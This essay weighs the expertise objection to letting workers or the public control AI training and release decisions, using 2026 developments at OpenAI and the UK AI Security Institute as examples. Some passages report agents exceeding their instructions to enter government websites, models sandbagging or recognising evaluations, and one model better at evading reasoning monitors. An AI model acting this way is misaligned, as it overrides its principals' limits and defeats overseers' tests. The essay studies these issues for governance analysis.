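# The expertise objection to democratic control of safety decisions in AI development

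## The decisions at stake and who would share in them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems decide largely for themselves which systems to train, how to test them and when to release them. Some political theorists and politicians want workers, citizens or their representatives to share control of those decisions. The expertise objection is that these groups should not share control, because they cannot judge the risks. Defenders of democratic control mainly reply that this is the old argument for guardianship, which is rule by a supposedly better qualified minority whose authority the governed cannot take back. They say the argument fails for companies as it does for states.

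The dispute is about safety-critical decisions, which are decisions about training, testing or releasing an AI system in which a mistake could cause serious harm. An AI company also sets prices, hires staff and rents offices, and hardly anyone thinks that a say in those matters requires expertise in machine learning. But board members vote on whatever the board decides, so a plan to share control of the company's ordinary business will usually share control of safety-critical decisions too.

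### Training, testing and release

An AI model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During a training run, computers feed it text and other data, set it practice tasks, and adjust the numbers until its answers improve. Its abilities emerge as training goes on, without anyone programming them individually, and some of them surprise the developer. So the developer has to decide whether to start a run and, once it is under way, whether to continue, given what the partly trained model can already do.

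OpenAI faced the second of these choices in August 2026. After internal tests of an unfinished model called Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had a "critical" ability to attack computer systems, and it slowed development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In late September it paused training of its most advanced models. By then it had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorization, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

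Decisions about testing are harder to see from outside. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold, and somebody has to choose which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, and what result should cause alarm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates how much choice there is. In a May 2026 statement, the company still described the framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each, it looks for abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether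 or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI's testers first run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company's safety advisers can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They still treat the result as a lower bound, because better tools may later draw out more. The model may also be "sandbagging", or performing differently under test than it would in real use. The advisers therefore judge all the evidence together, and two competent people could read the same scores differently.

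Finally, a company can choose to release only part of what a model can do. By September 1, 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model could "find previously unknown security flaws" and, given the right tools and access, work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company chose to release Astra generally but reserve its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. That group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI withheld a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, entirely. It was more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head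 of safety systems told the press that it "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont reported.

Executives now make these decisions, with advice from safety staff and some supervision from the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, describes the committee as "supposedly" having an effective right of approval, enough to halt a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, after in-house specialists have assessed the risks. The board and a trust that appoints some of its members normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only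 when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make much of the risk unavoidable.

The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI give ordinary employees information and a channel for complaints, but not a vote. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 of its staff, and OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of test results.

### An invented release case

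Suppose a developer has finished training a model that writes and repairs software better than anything on sale. Customers are waiting, and every month of delay costs the company a lot of money and may let a rival catch up. Tests show that the model can also find unknown flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies run, and write working attacks on them. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests and has built a monitor to catch those it fails to refuse. Together these stop nine in ten attempts by hired testers. Nobody knows how many real attackers would try, or how much more skilful they would be than the testers. Hospitals could also use the model to find and fix their flaws first.

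The developer can release the model to everyone, delay it while engineers improve the safeguards, or restrict it to customers the company has vetted.

### Which people, and how much power

Workers at an AI company differ in expertise, and a worker representative, whom the workforce chooses to take part in the firm's decisions, could come from any part of the staff. A representative from the technical staff, who train and test the models, might well have run the evaluations in the release case, while one from sales, law or customer support may know no more about cyberattacks than most members of the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of recommendations to AI companies from a group that works on public participation in AI, favours including the widest possible range of workers, from elite engineers to quality testers and support staff. It also warns that employees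 may lack the information they need and that a small number of them stand to make a great deal of money, so the public cannot simply count on them to act in its interest. In the release case, an engineer with shares in the company has a financial reason to want the model on sale.

Contractors and data workers also do much of the work, though they are not employees. They label examples and rate a model's answers, often through outsourcing firms and often in poorer countries. An election limited to employees would leave them out. In *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, the International High-level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, set up by the Spanish government, proposes that firms at the head of a supply chain identify and disclose all such workers so that they can be brought into the firm's system of representation.

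Lay citizens and elected officials could share in these decisions from outside the company. A lay representative decides on behalf of the public without specialist training, and may be elected, appointed or chosen by lot. Elected officials are the familiar kind. Voters can remove them, and they have staff and legal powers. The essay *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* in Jacobin, a socialist magazine, rejects control by officials as well as by shareholders or engineers, and proposes starting with the question of whom AI affects and how deeply. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a rotating council of experts and members of the public, to which a company could hand its most contentious questions.

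Any of these groups could have a little power or a lot. Consultation obliges the company to listen. For example, management must inform and consult European Works Councils, which are bodies of employee delegates in large multinational firms, and meets them once a year. In the release case, a council with these rights could argue for delay, but the company could still put the model on sale the next day.

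A veto is stronger, but it only lets its holder block a choice, not make one. Its effect depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. If a finished model stays off the market until both sides approve it, either side can prevent its release. But if a training run continues until both sides agree to stop it, either side can keep it going.

Holders of a minority of board seats can see the company's papers and take part in board discussions, but their votes change the outcome only when the other directors disagree among themselves. Holders of a majority can make the decision themselves and can usually dismiss an executive who ignores it. The Collective Intelligence Project's council could have almost any degree of power, since the proposal leaves open whether the council's decisions would bind the company and whether it would hold a board seat.

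### Three proposals for the boardroom

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, proposes adding a chamber that represents workers alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would together elect the firm's top management, and the main strategic decisions would need a majority in each. Ferreras calls this economic bicameralism, and compares a company governed by shareholders alone to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. Worker cooperatives would go further, but existing corporations could add a second chamber now. The scheme's effect would depend on what counts as a main strategic decision. The release of a flagship model surely would, but the choice of one evaluation over another might never reach either chamber, although it could determine what both later believe about the model.

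Ferreras is also the first-named author of the full report by Spain's Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, published in February 2026. The report covers companies in general, including AI developers. The committee would reserve one third of board seats for worker representatives, as Sweden does, in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees, and half in larger firms. The workforce would elect these directors, who would have the same rights and duties as the other directors, including access to strategic information. Alternatively, a firm and its workers could agree to give the works council, an elected body of employees with legal rights in the company, a voting weight equal to the board's.

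Workers can hold half the seats on a board without holding half the power. Under Germany's system of codetermination, workers elect part of a company's supervisory board. In large companies they elect half, but Ferreras points out that the shareholders' side picks the chair, who has the deciding vote. The committee has in mind the stricter German model of full parity, which applies in coal and steel.

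The committee would also let works councils veto the introduction of AI systems in the workplace, for instance to recruit or monitor staff. This power covers how employers use AI and would do little to govern its development. In the release case, a hospital's works council could keep the new model out of the hospital's staff management, but the model would still be on the market, where an attacker might buy it.

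Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, would turn to the public instead of the workforce. His US Senate campaign, Abdul for Senate, published its AI plan, *First, Do No Harm*, in June 2026, and he won the Michigan seat in November (Guillen, *El-Sayed becomes first Muslim U.S. senator*, 2026). At every company developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, the plan would give half the board seats plus one to directors elected by the public or appointed by public authorities. It does not specify which, and it reserves no seats for workers. These directors could not return to a job at a major technology company after their term. A separate public agency, modelled on the US medicines regulator, would evaluate models before release.

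El-Sayed built on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders would use the fund's votes and an equal number of board seats to block harmful decisions. With El-Sayed's extra seat, public directors who agreed among themselves could order a delay even if every shareholder director voted against it.

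A new majority on a company's board might still have little control over a particular release, because the decision may never reach the board. Under Anthropic's present rules, most decisions to develop or release a model do not need the board's approval. At OpenAI, the leadership makes these decisions and a committee oversees them. To have much control, the new majority would first have to change those procedures or be ready to replace the executives.

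### Why they want democratic control

The debate often starts from the parallel-case argument, which holds that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it is also justified in governing firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* distinguishes intrinsic reasons for this view, which appeal to people's equal moral standing or their freedom from the arbitrary power of others, from instrumental reasons, which appeal to results such as a fairer distribution of wealth or a more stable political democracy. The Spanish committee relies on an intrinsic reason, the "consent of the governed". Because a company's decisions govern its workers' lives, the workers should have a share in making them. Ferreras adds the instrumental argument that companies learn about their own systems long before regulators do, so outside rules tend to come too late, stifle good work along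 with bad, or suit the companies. She wants AI workers, whom she considers the real experts, to have power inside the firm to counterbalance the profit motive. El-Sayed argues that a handful of companies shape everyone's safety while answering only to their investors, and that they owe the public because they built their products on taxpayer-funded research and data the public created.

These reasons favour different people. If being subject to a company's orders entitles people to a vote, the vote belongs to the workforce, and it is hard to see why data workers should be excluded. If exposure to harm entitles people to a vote, the patients of a hospital that an attacker might shut down have a better claim than the developer's sales staff. Many of those patients may live outside the United States, where El-Sayed's public directors would have no voters to answer to.

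## The expertise objection, premise by premise

Opponents of worker control used the expertise objection against ordinary companies long before anyone raised it about AI. Managers have to decide on investment, production engineering, contracts, pay and budgets, and many employees know little about any of these. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

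1. People who lack the expertise to govern a complex institution sufficiently well should not govern it.
2. Firms are complex institutions, and workers lack the expertise to govern them sufficiently well.
3. Therefore workers should not govern firms.

González-Ricoy does not endorse the argument and answers it by comparing firms with states, since states are also complex and many citizens know little about governing them. But two words in the argument are ambiguous and need clarifying before we consider that reply. "Workers" could mean every worker, most workers, or the workforce acting through elected representatives, and a workforce in which hardly anyone can read a balance sheet might still elect someone who can. "Govern" could mean running the company from day to day, or choosing and supervising the people who run it.

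### Adding outsiders and alternatives

If a cooperative bakery makes a bad investment, its members lose wages and perhaps their jobs. An observer might think they should have hired a better manager and still think the mistake was theirs to make. Hebenton (2022) argues similarly in *Relational Equality and Democracy in Managing Economic Enterprises* that nobody normally forces adults to follow medical advice about their own bodies, because the freedom to decide includes the freedom to make mistakes and learn from them.

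The release case is different. If the model helps an attacker shut down a hospital, the patients suffer, and they do not work for the developer, had no vote for its worker directors and may never have heard of the model. A version of the objection for safety-critical decisions should therefore include a premise about outsiders. It also needs a premise about alternatives, because the fact that one group judges risks badly is no reason to prefer another group that judges them just as badly. The argument then runs:

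1. People who cannot competently judge the risks of a decision that could cause serious harm should not control it.
2. Safety-critical decisions in AI could cause serious harm, and lay and worker representatives cannot competently judge the risks.
3. Mistakes would fall largely on outsiders who did not choose those representatives.
4. Better qualified people are available to decide.
5. Therefore lay and worker representatives should not control safety-critical decisions.

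This objection is harder to answer than the version for ordinary firms. Robert Dahl, the American political scientist who gave the parallel-case argument its best-known form, had a reply to people who doubted workers' business judgement (Mayer 2001, *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*). He argued that an investor can sell the shares of a failing company more easily than a worker can find another job, so a worker with moderate foresight has at least as much reason to care about the company's long-term health. That is a reason to trust workers with the company's future, but not with the hospital's. If the company needs the sales to survive, workers who fear for their jobs may want the model released.

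But the premise about outsiders also counts against leaving these decisions with executives, because the patients did not choose the executives either. El-Sayed's plan could take a form in which American voters elect a majority of the board. American patients would then have a say in choosing the directors, so the premise would no longer apply to them, though it would still apply to patients abroad. The premise is therefore a stronger objection to control by workers alone than to control by the public.

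### Why power might depend on competence

Even Dahl made the right to workplace democracy depend partly on competence. Mayer reports that Dahl requires, among other conditions, an association's adult members to be roughly equally well qualified to decide which matters need a binding collective decision. Mayer considers this in many respects the decisive premise of Dahl's case.

*The Right to a Competent Electorate*, by Jason Brennan (2011), a critic of universal suffrage, offers the best moral support for making competence a condition of power. Brennan imagines three juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts the defendant anyway. The second follows some of the evidence but convicts out of wishful thinking and belief in bizarre conspiracies. The third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that in each case the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, and the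 government would act unjustly by knowingly enforcing it. This holds even if the defendant is guilty, because the fault lies in how the jurors reached their verdict. It also holds if the jurors decided all their other cases carefully, because this defendant's freedom depends on this case.

Brennan draws the competence principle from these examples. Under this principle, it is unjust to take people's lives, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, by force or the threat of force, if the body that made the decision was incompetent or morally unreasonable, or if it made that decision in an incompetent and unreasonable way. He argues that nobody should have to bear undue risk, and that those who make a momentous decision owe adequate care to people who cannot escape it. He applies the principle to police officers, judges, ministers and central bankers, and then to voters,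 which leads him to propose restricting the vote.

Brennan's wording of the principle does not quite cover the release case, because a developer that sells a model threatens nobody with force, and the attacker is the one who harms the patients. But his reasoning about risk applies more widely. He describes a physician who treats bronchitis by consulting a witchdoctor, who throws alphabet soup into burning fat and reads the letters. By luck, they spell the name of a drug. The physician acts wrongly even if it is the right drug and the patient could refuse it. Forcing the patient to take it would only make the wrong worse. A careless release likewise exposes other people to serious danger by relying on a method too unreliable for the stakes, and the hospital's patients cannot refuse the risk.

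However, the jury comparison has a weakness as support for the expertise objection, because Brennan's bad jurors are inattentive, irrational or bigoted rather than lacking in specialist training. American courts pick potential jurors at random from the adults of an area and dismiss some for bias or certain kinds of incompetence, but they do not require a chemist on the jury in a poisoning case. A lay representative who had studied the test results, questioned the testers and thought about the answers would not resemble any of Brennan's three juries.

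A defender of the objection can answer that some tasks demand more than attention and good sense. Judges need law degrees and, as Brennan points out, not just anyone can run the US central bank. That seems right, but the defender still has to show that deciding on a release is more like running a central bank than like reaching a verdict, and the jury comparison does not show this.

The comparison with jurors also creates a difficulty for executives. Brennan treats the dismissal of biased jurors as an attempt to honour the competence principle. A court would hardly keep a juror who stood to make a fortune from a conviction, and an executive whose shares will rise if the model goes on sale is in a similar position, however much they know about cyberattacks. Brennan does not discuss companies, but his standard has a moral part as well as an intellectual one, and anyone who applies it to lay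 representatives has to apply both parts to the people who decide now.

### A minimum standard or a comparison

The objection can mean either that representatives fall below some minimum level of competence or that they are less competent than the people who would otherwise decide. González-Ricoy's first premise sets a minimum, which he describes as "some specific level of competency". Brennan's principle also sets a minimum, disqualifying people who fall below it without giving the most competent a right to rule.

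Hebenton finds the comparative reading more credible and, following the political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras, calls it the objection from comparative expertise. On this reading, ordinary workers may have some ability to manage a company, but others would do it better. Hebenton finds it plausible that most workers in a large, complex firm would make worse decisions than the chief executive if they took over the job.

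The two readings can lead to different conclusions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose executives misjudge one release in twenty, while a board of lay representatives with the same advisers misjudges one in ten. If society can tolerate one mistake in five, the lay board meets the minimum, though it is less reliable than the executives. If society can tolerate only one in a hundred, neither group meets the minimum. The absolute reading then supports keeping such models off the market, or not building them, until somebody can judge them reliably, rather than leaving the decisions to executives.

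The comparative reading avoids that result, but it can exclude too many people. If being less competent than someone else disqualifies a person from deciding, the chief executive must defer to the head of testing, who must defer to a better tester at a rival company. Few people who raise the objection want that. They presumably mean that the gap in competence is large and the stakes are high enough for it to matter.

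The relevant comparison is between two boards, each with its advisers. Neither a chief executive nor a lay representative would decide on a release alone, so comparing them without advisers reveals little. Hebenton makes this point about exchanging jobs, which is not the same as democratic management.

Even so, the second board might choose its advisers badly. Hebenton discusses the philosopher Christopher McMahon's suggestion that it may take expertise to recognise expertise, which is why academic researchers certify one another. If that is true of AI safety, lay directors might be unable to tell a good head of safety from a merely confident one, and their lack of knowledge would do damage even if they left every technical decision to staff. Hebenton replies that elected worker representatives could acquire the necessary experience and training as well as shareholders' representatives can.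 The reply is more convincing for budgets, which many people learn to read, than for test results that specialists may interpret differently.

### No final say, no veto, no seat

The objection's conclusion is that these representatives should not "control" safety-critical decisions. How much power that rules out depends on what the word covers.

At its most modest, the objection is that lay people should not have the final say. The premises support this directly, because a lay majority on the board that misunderstood the test results could put the model on sale against the advice of everyone who had tested it.

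The same premises give less support to the conclusion that lay or worker representatives should have no veto. Representatives who can only block releases cannot put a dangerous model on the market, though they can keep a useful one off it, which is a real loss. But the safety version of the objection rests on the serious harm a dangerous system could do, and this veto can only prevent such a system's release. A veto over halting a training run or adding safeguards is far more worrying, because it could prolong the danger. Someone could therefore accept the objection and still let lay representatives block releases, provided they could not block a pause.

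The objection's strongest conclusion is that non-specialists should not even have a seat on the board. Justifying this would require evidence that boards decide worse with them present, even when the other directors can outvote them. Brennan makes this kind of argument about voters. He holds that every vote is a share of power over other people and needs a justification, even if it never changes a result. He adds that a jury's verdict loses its authority if some of the jurors turn out to be rabid racists, even if the rest were reasonable. But a racist juror has a motive to decide wrongly, which a director without technical training need not have. Such a director might ask useful questions, such as why the safeguards stop nine attacks in ten and what happens after the tenth.

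### Efficiency, speed, secrecy and property

People who make the expertise objection often have other worries about democratic control. Each could be justified even if lay and worker representatives judged risks perfectly, so answering the expertise objection does not resolve them.

The best-known objection to workplace democracy concerns efficiency. Walters, in *On the Efficiency Objection to Workplace Democracy*, lists five grounds for it, drawn from the economist Gregory Dow. Workers might abuse the firm's assets, the firm might fail to monitor their work, and outside investors might decline to invest. Workers might also have to put all their capital into the firm that pays their wages, and collective decisions might take more resources to reach. All five problems could arise even if every worker were a highly skilled engineer.

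Walters also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who uses the best study he knows to put the cost of German codetermination at about 26 percent of shareholder value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later research that found only limited differences between German firms with and without codetermination. Whichever is right, a company's share price is poor evidence of whether its worker directors understood the papers they were given.

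Speed is also a separate matter from expertise. González-Ricoy discusses an argument by the philosopher Jeffrey Moriarty that companies face harsher competition than states, so their managers need wide powers and the ability to use them quickly. Nearly half of the American firms that started in 2000 failed within five years. But experts can be slow, and a layperson with the authority to stop a training run could do it in a minute. In the release case, the two concerns may even favour opposite choices, because the fear that a rival will get ahead is a reason to release the model now, while expert doubts about its safeguards are a reason to wait. González-Ricoy also replies to Moriarty that workers can elect managers and leave them wide powers, which would keep most of the speed.

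Secrecy is a concern because the test results in the release case would describe unknown flaws in hospital software and the methods that got past the model's safeguards, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. But training in computer security does not make people discreet, and an expert can leak the results as easily as a nurse can. A company worried about leaks should vet its directors and limit how many people see the details.

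The argument from property is that those who supply a company's capital should govern it. This argument doesn't depend on knowledge, since an heir who has never read a risk report has the same claim as a founder who wrote the code. But people have long conflated it with the argument from expertise. Gosseries (2008), in *Taking Workplace Democracy Seriously*, quotes a 1776 letter in which John Adams, the future US president, asked whether people without property were not "too little acquainted" with public affairs to judge them rightly. Adams was treating property as a sign of competence. If competence is the concern, it makes more sense to assess it directly than to infer it from what people own.

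### Whom the objection excludes

A worker representative may be one of the people who tested the model, so it is wrong to claim that no worker representative can judge the risks. The objection has to be that an election may pick people without regard to what they know. Testers' knowledge also has limits. A researcher who tests models for help with biological weapons may know little about hospital networks, and a specialist in hospital networks may have no idea how many criminals would try to misuse the model.

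Sales staff may know little about cyberattacks, but they may know better than the testers which customers the company can reliably vet. That knowledge matters if the company decides to restrict access to the model. Data workers who have rated thousands of answers may have noticed which kinds of request get past the model's refusals, but few of them could say what a working attack would do to a power company. If only people competent to judge the whole risk may vote, neither group qualifies, though a sensible company would still consult both.

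A group of citizens chosen by lottery might include a nurse who has worked during a hospital computer failure, but most members would start with no relevant knowledge. Elected officials would know little more about the technical questions, but they have staff to help them.

If González-Ricoy's argument defeats control by workers, it also defeats control by shareholders. Replacing "workers" with "shareholders" changes the second premise to the claim that shareholders lack the expertise to govern complex firms. That is plainly true of many shareholders, since buying a share takes money but no knowledge of AI. Gosseries finds it implausible that shareholders, especially small amateur ones, are "so massively more competent" than workers, who spend at least a third of their time in firms.

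The obvious defence is that shareholders only elect the directors, who appoint managers to run the company, and that large investors employ analysts to watch both. According to Mayer, Dahl anticipated this defence and expected a modern Plato to argue that shareholders and the managers they appoint judge a firm's long-term good better than its rank and file do.

But employees can also appoint managers through a board. Dahl observed in The New York Review of Books in 1970 that managers in American corporations had begun to move from firm to firm, and he did not see why a board elected by employees could not select them. A publicly elected board could hire from the same pool. McMahon's worry that it takes expertise to recognise expertise applies to all these boards, including the one shareholders elect. If appointing competent people is enough to justify shareholder control, it can justify control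 by workers or the public too.

When a cyberattack evaluation comes before the board, directors with a background in law or banking have to rely on what specialists tell them, as a lay representative would. A strict minimum of technical competence would therefore bar these directors, as well as lay representatives, from voting on the release.

A defender of the objection could accept all of this and conclude that neither shareholders nor workers nor the public should control safety-critical decisions. This position is consistent, but it does not support the present arrangement, in which executives decide and answer to a board. On the comparative reading, control should go to whoever judges the risks best. Those people may work for a public agency, or they may be the company's own safety researchers, in which case the objection supports giving power to a particular group of workers.

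For the objection to justify leaving safety-critical decisions to experts, four claims would have to be true:

- Experts know enough about the risks of advanced AI to judge them clearly better than a well-briefed outsider could.
- The questions that settle these decisions are technical. How often the safeguards fail is a technical question, but it is less clear that expertise can settle how much danger to hospitals is acceptable in return for better software.
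- Lay and worker representatives cannot judge the technical questions well enough, even with time, evidence and advisers of their own.
- Greater knowledge gives those who have it the authority to decide for other people. Brennan's principle does not depend on this claim, because it only disqualifies the incompetent. It takes a further step to conclude that the experts may decide instead.

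## How much experts know about the risks of advanced AI

A company's testers know things about advanced AI that a nurse or a senator does not. That is not enough to support the expertise objection, because a release decision draws on several kinds of knowledge.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), defines an expert in a field as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people, and who has the skill to find true answers to new questions. That skill matters in AI safety because each new model raises questions that no earlier report answers. Goldman also requires an expert to know a good deal about the field, so a subject has no experts if everyone is still largely ignorant of it, even if some people know more than others.

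People can be wrong about who knows what, and they can be sure of false beliefs, so neither reputation nor confidence is the same as expertise. Someone famous for designing AI models may know very little about how criminals choose their targets. Expertise is also narrow. A writer with a doctorate in physics admits in *The Role of Experts and Science in Democracy* (2023) to having no idea which approach to controlled nuclear fusion is the most promising.

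In the release case, the developer needs answers to four questions:

- What can the model do under test? Here, can it find unknown flaws in hospital software and write working attacks on them?
- Do the tests show what it would do in use, with real customers and real networks?
- How would people misuse it? How many would try, and how would hospitals and rival companies respond?
- How likely is a rare disaster, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals across a whole country?

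### What a model can do under test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest range so far, called Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path that the builders planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to find a way in that the specialists had not planned.

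GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to succeed, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's staff watched the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behaviour the staff had not seen in their ranges before. They concluded that the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

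A lay body such as a citizens' assembly could ask for such a test, but it could not secure the network or check from the records whether a model had taken control of it or only hit a fault in the simulation. Even the specialists made a mistake in the setup, which gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the mistake, but only another specialist could judge how much it helped the models.

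Testing safeguards takes similar skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes switching off the separate filters around the model to see whether it would refuse dangerous requests by itself. An early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. A user of the finished product would not have noticed this weakness, because the versions with all safeguards switched on refused these requests throughout.

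But experts can measure an ability without being able to predict it. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". In April, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed an easier range in only 3 of 10 attempts. That range was a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already risen so far above AISI's earlier trend lines that reliable forecasting had become uncertain.

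Experts therefore know what a model can do under test today, as the expertise objection assumes. They know much less about what the next model will be able to do, which a developer would want to know before starting a training run.

### Whether a test shows what a model would do in use

AISI ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. AISI has also noted that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts. A real network with a good security team would be harder to attack than the simulation, while a hospital running old, badly maintained software might be easier. Specialists can list these differences, but they can't tell from the test how much each one matters.

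A model may also be sandbagging, which requires it to recognise that it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers sometimes find remarks there that the situation looks like an evaluation. OpenAI treats this as one form of "metagaming", meaning reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario the testers have set up.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 describes the model's tests and safeguards. According to the summary relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards closely, concludes that without a change of course future Astra models will always be aware of being tested. The reported result doesn't establish this, because it shows only an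 increase from one model to the next. A model that recognises a test may also behave as it would have otherwise. OpenAI says that metagaming causes no harm in itself, though a model would need it to get around monitoring.

The testers' main tool is also imperfect. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 16 percent of samples. Forkast reported a figure of 43 percent for an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many and written about it less often. OpenAI has warned that metagaming, or reasoning about how one is being evaluated, may not stay legible in a model's written reasoning.

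A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some results much more than others. If a model broke into Zero Energy, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised a test. But if it refuses to help an attacker during an evaluation, or fails at a dangerous task, the testers can't be sure it would do the same elsewhere. Alarming results about a model's abilities are therefore more trustworthy than reassuring ones. In the release case, there is firm evidence that the model can write attacks but weaker evidence that it will refuse to.

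Developers are trying to make tests more like ordinary use. To forecast misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. This should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but the staff's tasks may not resemble requests from criminals or hospitals.

Where no test settles the matter, specialists have to rely on judgement, and they often disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied this while building a benchmark for AI models. They had ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, score 135 research proposals that an AI model had written. Each set of three proposals responded to one problem, and some problems concerned the gap between tests and use. One was to propose research that would help when a defence scores well on benchmarks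 but new kinds of attack get through once the product is on sale.

Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the other pair only 53 percent of the time, about what chance would give. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It reached 68 percent only among preferences that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence afterwards, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others had more mundane causes, such as someone misreading a proposal.

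For the benchmark, they kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would match these choices 77 percent of the time, while the best AI model matched 60 percent of them.

The 77 percent figure measures agreement with a colleague rather than accuracy, because nobody yet knows which proposals would have produced the better research. It also covers only the cases where one researcher saw a clear difference. Senior researchers might agree more often, and judging a proposal is different from judging a release. But the low agreement before filtering is a reason for a board not to treat one safety researcher's opinion as the view of the field. The study had no lay participants, so it cannot show whether specialists judge better than outsiders.

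Specialists are better placed than laypeople to judge whether test results will hold in actual use, mainly because they know how a reassuring result could mislead. A layperson who saw that the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten might not think to ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. But specialists can know that this error exists without knowing how large it is.

### How people would misuse a model

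Researchers can measure how much a model helps an attacker by giving one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, then comparing how well they do on a harmless version of the task. This shows what people could do with the model, but not how many would try or how hospitals would protect themselves, which depend on what the people involved want and believe.

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubts that experts can predict how people will behave. His *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) criticises technocracy, which he understands broadly as treating politics as a series of problems to solve. Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, explains that on Friedman's account would-be technocrats need to know which problems are real and serious, what causes them, which actions would solve or reduce them, and what those actions would cost, including unintended costs. Nearly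 all of this requires predicting behaviour, because a policy works only if people respond to it as the policymaker hopes.

Friedman argues that people's responses depend on their own webs of belief, which vary and are hard for an outsider to discover. Economists often predict behaviour from incentives alone, as if everyone understood those incentives in the same way. In the release case, a company might restrict the model to vetted customers because it assumes hospitals will use it to repair their software. Hospitals have a strong incentive to do so, since nobody wants a hospital shut down. But one hospital's managers may believe the repairs would break an old scanner, and another's may distrust code written by AI. If enough hospitals delay, the company will have given up sales without making many patients safer.

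Worse, in Friedman's view, experts tend not to notice what they are missing, which he calls radical ignorance. He thinks the demand for predictions favours people who are willing to make them and sound sure. Long training in economics does not protect against this, and could even make a person overconfident.

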